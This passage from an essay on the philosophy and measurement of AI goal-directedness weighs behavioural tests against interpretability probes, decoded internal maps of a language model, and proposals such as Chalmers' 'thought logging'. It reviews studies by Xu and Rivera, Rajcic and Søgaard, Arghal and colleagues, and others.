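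In practice, Shimi agrees with Ngo that learning about a system's goals requires studying how it works. They differ over systems that would behave identically in every situation but think differently. Ngo believes that nobody could build two generally intelligent systems like this without an infinite table, so the case shouldn't influence the concept, just as an engineer comparing the lengths of a rocket engine and a door handle doesn't need a notion of length that works at the speed of light. They also differ over how much an observer can learn from behaviour without assumptions about how the system thinks. Shimi expects an observer could learn a lot, but came to see this as less settled.

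### Two systems that behave alike

Some arithmetic supports Ngo. Suppose a robot mouse smells cheese on the left or the right before each choice, then looks up its move in a table with an entry for every possible series of smells. The table needs 2,046 entries for ten choices and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for a hundred, far more than any computer could store. A robot that copes with long tasks must therefore have something more compact than a table inside it.

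It is far-fetched that two systems with different insides would behave identically when the behaviour is complicated, but not when it is simple. In an ordinary maze, a robot that follows the very simple rule "go towards the smell" makes the same moves as one that stores the goal of getting cheese and works out how to reach it. Testing them with an empty box that smells of cheese would tell them apart, but an observer who had examined their programs could predict the result without running the test. If no test could ever tell the robots apart, looking inside wouldn't improve any prediction about what they will do.

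Looking inside may not even settle the case of the mice with opposite likes. Suppose an engineer opens robot versions of both and finds that one stores 1 for cheese and picks the option with the higher number, while the other stores −1 and picks the lower. The engineer could read the second robot's numbers as values, so that it dislikes cheese and picks what it likes least, or as costs, so that it likes cheese and picks the option with the lowest cost. Even after seeing every part of both robots, the engineer still has to decide which reading to use.

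Other uses of the same numbers could help settle the matter. If the robot that picks the lower number also learned to repeat whatever had led to a high number, the engineer would have some reason to call the numbers values and the choices perverse. But that learning would eventually show in the robot's behaviour too.

### A mouse that represents only something yellow

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a different problem for the representational view. They imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. In their view, the mouse can have the goal of finding cheese without the whole goal being in its head, because the environment partly determines the goal. Likewise, an astronaut heading for the Evening Star is on the way to Venus, even if only an astronomer knows that the two are the same.

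Whether the mouse's internal state represents cheese or yellow things depends on what makes a state represent something. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers describes two kinds of principle that most theories rely on. According to information principles, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those in which the system evolved or learned. According to use principles, a state represents what it leads the system to act on. Chalmers notes that many people doubt either kind is enough by itself.

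Suppose the mouse learned in a maze where the only yellow things were fifty pieces of cheese, and someone later adds five yellow balls. The state becomes active for all 55 objects. Both labels fit every case while the mouse was learning, but now "yellow" fits all of them and "cheese" fits 91%. If the mouse runs to a ball but doesn't eat it, its use of the state supports "yellow" when it runs and "cheese" when it stops.

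The same difficulty arises with the program that learned with red doors. An observer who finds a state that becomes active at red doors can't tell whether it stands for doors or for red things without showing the program a blue door or a red box. The same experiment would have distinguished the two goals by behaviour. Looking inside still has an advantage, because the observer can check the state without letting the program act.

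A system may also reach an outcome without representing it. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of mice whose brain cells encoded how far the mice had progressed through a task. In their reading, the mice didn't need to represent the goal explicitly to reach it. Under a strict representational definition, these mice would not have had a goal. One could reply that progress is always progress towards something, but an observer who says this is no longer pointing to a state that represents the outcome.

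### Training a classifier to find goals

A neural network's internal states aren't labeled, so researchers often use a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some feature from numbers inside the network. Those numbers can be the network's weights, which stay fixed after training, or its activations, which it computes for each input.

Besides their work on small artificial worlds, Xu and Rivera tried this method on a language model, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some copies on mathematics problems with a score for every token, and others with a score for only one random token in each text. They see the sparser scoring as similar to training with rare rewards, which should favour systems that look far ahead. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of copy by their activations, then applied it to copies trained on other mathematics problems. As they had hoped, its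 output was highest for copies scored on one token per text, lower for those scored on ten, and lowest for those scored on every token.

The way a model was trained therefore leaves traces in its activations that a classifier can recognise on new material. But these traces may have nothing to do with goals. A model that learns from one random token per text has no obvious reason to look ahead, but it also gets much less correction from each text, so the classifier may have detected how much training changed the model rather than whether it looks ahead. Checking such a classifier would require knowing which systems are really goal-directed, and Xu and Rivera acknowledge that this is hard to establish.

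One of their checks failed. In a game where a taxi picks up passengers, they altered 70 to 80 of a trained policy's 500 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. They expected its goal-directedness score to fall, but the score stayed about the same. The classifier in this test examined policies rather than activations, so the failure isn't direct evidence about the language model. But it shows that a classifier can separate its training examples well without measuring what its makers intended it to measure.

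Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard think the reason is multiple realisability, meaning that networks can embody the same goal in so many ways that their weights share no common pattern. They concede that the type of classifier may explain the result, although they tried both linear and non-linear ones.

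That caveat matters more than they suggest. A network's weights determine everything it does, so they must have contained the information about which task it had learned. Anyone could have recovered that information by running each network on points from both tasks and seeing which task's points it sorted correctly, unless the same rule happened to solve both. The experiment suggests that raw weights are hard to interpret without knowing how the network uses them. For example, reordering a layer of ten internal units produces about 3.6 million different lists of weights that all compute the same thing.

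These networks also only sort points and never act on an environment, so they hardly have goals the way the cheese-seeking mouse does. Xu and Rivera's copies all came from one original model and probably kept much of its internal layout, which may be why a classifier could transfer between them. So Rajcic and Søgaard's result is a good reason not to expect one probe to work on unrelated systems, but weak evidence that nobody can find a goal inside a particular system.

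### The maps inside a language model

Arghal and colleagues combined both kinds of evidence in their study of GPT-OSS-20B. When a locked door blocked the way to the marked square, the model fetched the key and reached the square in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were the best available. But it was also drawn to keys that opened nothing. The researchers suspect that the goal in the prompt competed with an association from training, since keys often mean progress in games.

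They then trained probes to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid. For each square, a probe received the square's coordinates and activations from just before the model started reasoning, then predicted what was in the square. The better type of probe was right about 70% of the time. It did best on 11-by-11 grids, where it reached 75.7% and a linear probe reached 39.1%. The decoded maps usually included the true positions of the model and the marked square, but they also gave those labels to neighbouring squares and often missed walls.

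Such maps could help distinguish weak pursuit of a goal from pursuit based on mistaken beliefs, which results alone can't do. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were not the best on the real grid were the best on the decoded map. The figure ranged from 37.4% in mazes to 88.4% in grids with few walls. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate or fuzzy picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

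This is plausible, but the percentage needs its own chance baseline. A map unrelated to the model's choices that pointed in one of the four directions at random would still match a quarter of the mistaken moves. A map with two equally good directions, as is common in open grids, would match half. The 88.4% is well above both figures, but the 37.4% in mazes is much less impressive.

The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded maps did. About 87% of the moves were best on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded maps. Of the moves that were not best on the decoded map, 61% to 100% were best on the real grid, depending on the grid's size and walls. If the maps accurately showed what the model believed, its moves should fit them at least as well as they fit the real grid.

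Arghal and colleagues suggest that the gap arose because they picked only the most likely position for the model and for the marked square. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. However, with more candidates, every move also has more chances to count as the best.

The information inside the model changed as it reasoned. The accuracy of the maps fell from 75% to 60%. A decoder trained to predict the model's moves got the next one right 66.5% of the time after the reasoning, compared with 41.5% before it and 25% by guessing. Sequences of five moves were easier to decode before the reasoning than after it, but even then the decoder got only 7.3% of them completely right. Guessing would get about one in a thousand right, so the model seems to have had a rough plan before it wrote any reasoning.

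A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Arghal and colleagues took pairs of small grids that differed in the position of the model or the marked square and had different best moves. They copied activations from a run on one grid into a run on the other. Replacing activations in a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs. Replacing them in all layers at once did change it, but only when done at the tokens that describe the grid or those immediately before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is close to showing it a different grid, so this result reveals little about which state guides the move. Arghal and colleagues leave establishing causal links as an open challenge.

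Researchers have better causal evidence for a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. As Chalmers recounts, Li's team decoded the positions of the pieces from the network's activations, then altered those activations so that a black piece on one square would read as white. The network's next moves suited the altered board, so its internal representation of the board affected its moves. However, that representation is more like a belief about the board than a goal.

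### From beliefs to goals

Even a perfect map of the grid inside the model wouldn't show that its goal was to reach the marked square, because the map would include the square even if the model were avoiding it. More generally, Chalmers argues that an observer needs to know a system's attitude to what it represents. A system that represents a war may believe that one has started or aim to start one. Chalmers calls the study of such attitudes propositional interpretability. An experimenter could change the grid model's instruction from reaching the marked square to avoiding it. Anything that changed inside the model while the map stayed the same would be a candidate for the goal.

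Chalmers' long-term aim is "thought logging", an automatic record of a system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, then the judgement that a certain queen move will probably win, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers distinguishes active attitudes, which a network would encode in its activations, from inactive ones, which it would encode in its weights, so the log could cover dormant goals too. An observer could then say, without waiting for the next round, that the sleeping chess player still has the goal of winning.

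Current methods are far from this. They mostly test for statements researchers have thought of in advance, and most look for knowledge or belief rather than goals. The results can also be fragile. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see it, but didn't name the Eiffel Tower when given the start of a sentence about a tower in Rome.

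Some internal states do look more like goals. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) discuss "function vectors", which researchers have found in language models that learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. If the examples are words followed by their opposites, the vector represents the task of giving the opposite and causes the model to do so. They report an argument by the philosopher Williams that these vectors meet some of the conditions for being an intention, but not all.

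Friedman and Duede doubt that internal methods can establish what a model believes, wants or intends. Researchers have to choose the labels when they train a probe, and in the Othello research, classifying the features as "black" and "white" gave very different results from classifying them as "mine" and "yours". Friedman and Duede also compare two accounts of desire, and no probe can determine which is right. On one account, desire mainly requires a state with content that disposes the system to bring that content about. On the other, it requires enough of eight typical features, including taking pleasure in the outcome and paying attention to information about it. They suspect that perfect access to a model's insides may be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding out whether it has desires, because researchers would need to see how it behaves in varied environments.

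Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) are more optimistic. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they argue that language models meet key conditions for having internal representations under several philosophical theories. Those representations would be candidates for goals on the representational view, but a state that represents an outcome must also guide action to count as a goal. Chalmers' example of a use principle is that, roughly, a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. If that is what makes a state a desire, the representational view also depends on facts about behaviour.

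Interpretationists about the mind don't think that having a goal requires any particular internal state. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that, on this view, very simple creatures can have such attitudes, and that having them doesn't require consciousness or intelligence. Lederman and Simon Goldstein have since written a guide that applies interpretationism to what ChatGPT wants. An interpretationist can agree with Shimi that a lookup table and a thinker with the same behaviour have the same goals, and still use probes to find hypotheses worth testing.

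### What the observer still has to choose

Internal evidence is most helpful for a conventional chess program, because its code lists the possible moves and contains a formula that scores positions. An engineer can reverse the sign of that formula and watch the program play to lose. Nobody has to invent alternatives for this program, since it generates them itself. For a neural network, most of the observer's choices return in a different form:

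| Choice | What internal evidence can contribute | What the observer still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A state that predicts what the system will pursue in new situations | Whether to label that state "cheese" or "yellow" |
| Interval | Signs of a goal while the system is idle | When to record activations, such as before or after reasoning |
| Alternatives | The options that a searching program compares | What a probe or a decoded map would achieve by chance |
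| Threshold | Evidence of a goal even when the system fails to reach it | How accurate a probe must be, and how large an effect a change to the state must have |
| Causal model and boundary | The parts of the system that affect its actions | Whether to describe single units, a layer, the whole model, or the model with its prompt |

Better experiments can improve some of these choices. Researchers can try many labels on new inputs and keep the one that predicts best, and they can compare a probe with others trained on shuffled data. The level of description is harder to settle by experiment, because people can disagree about it even when they know exactly how a system works. Chalmers thinks that a thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching the temperature on its dial. Hubinger and colleagues' definition excludes the thermostat, because a thermostat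 doesn't search through possible actions. Examining the thermostat more closely wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it has few parts, none of them hidden, and the disagreement is about what kind of mechanism should count as having a goal.
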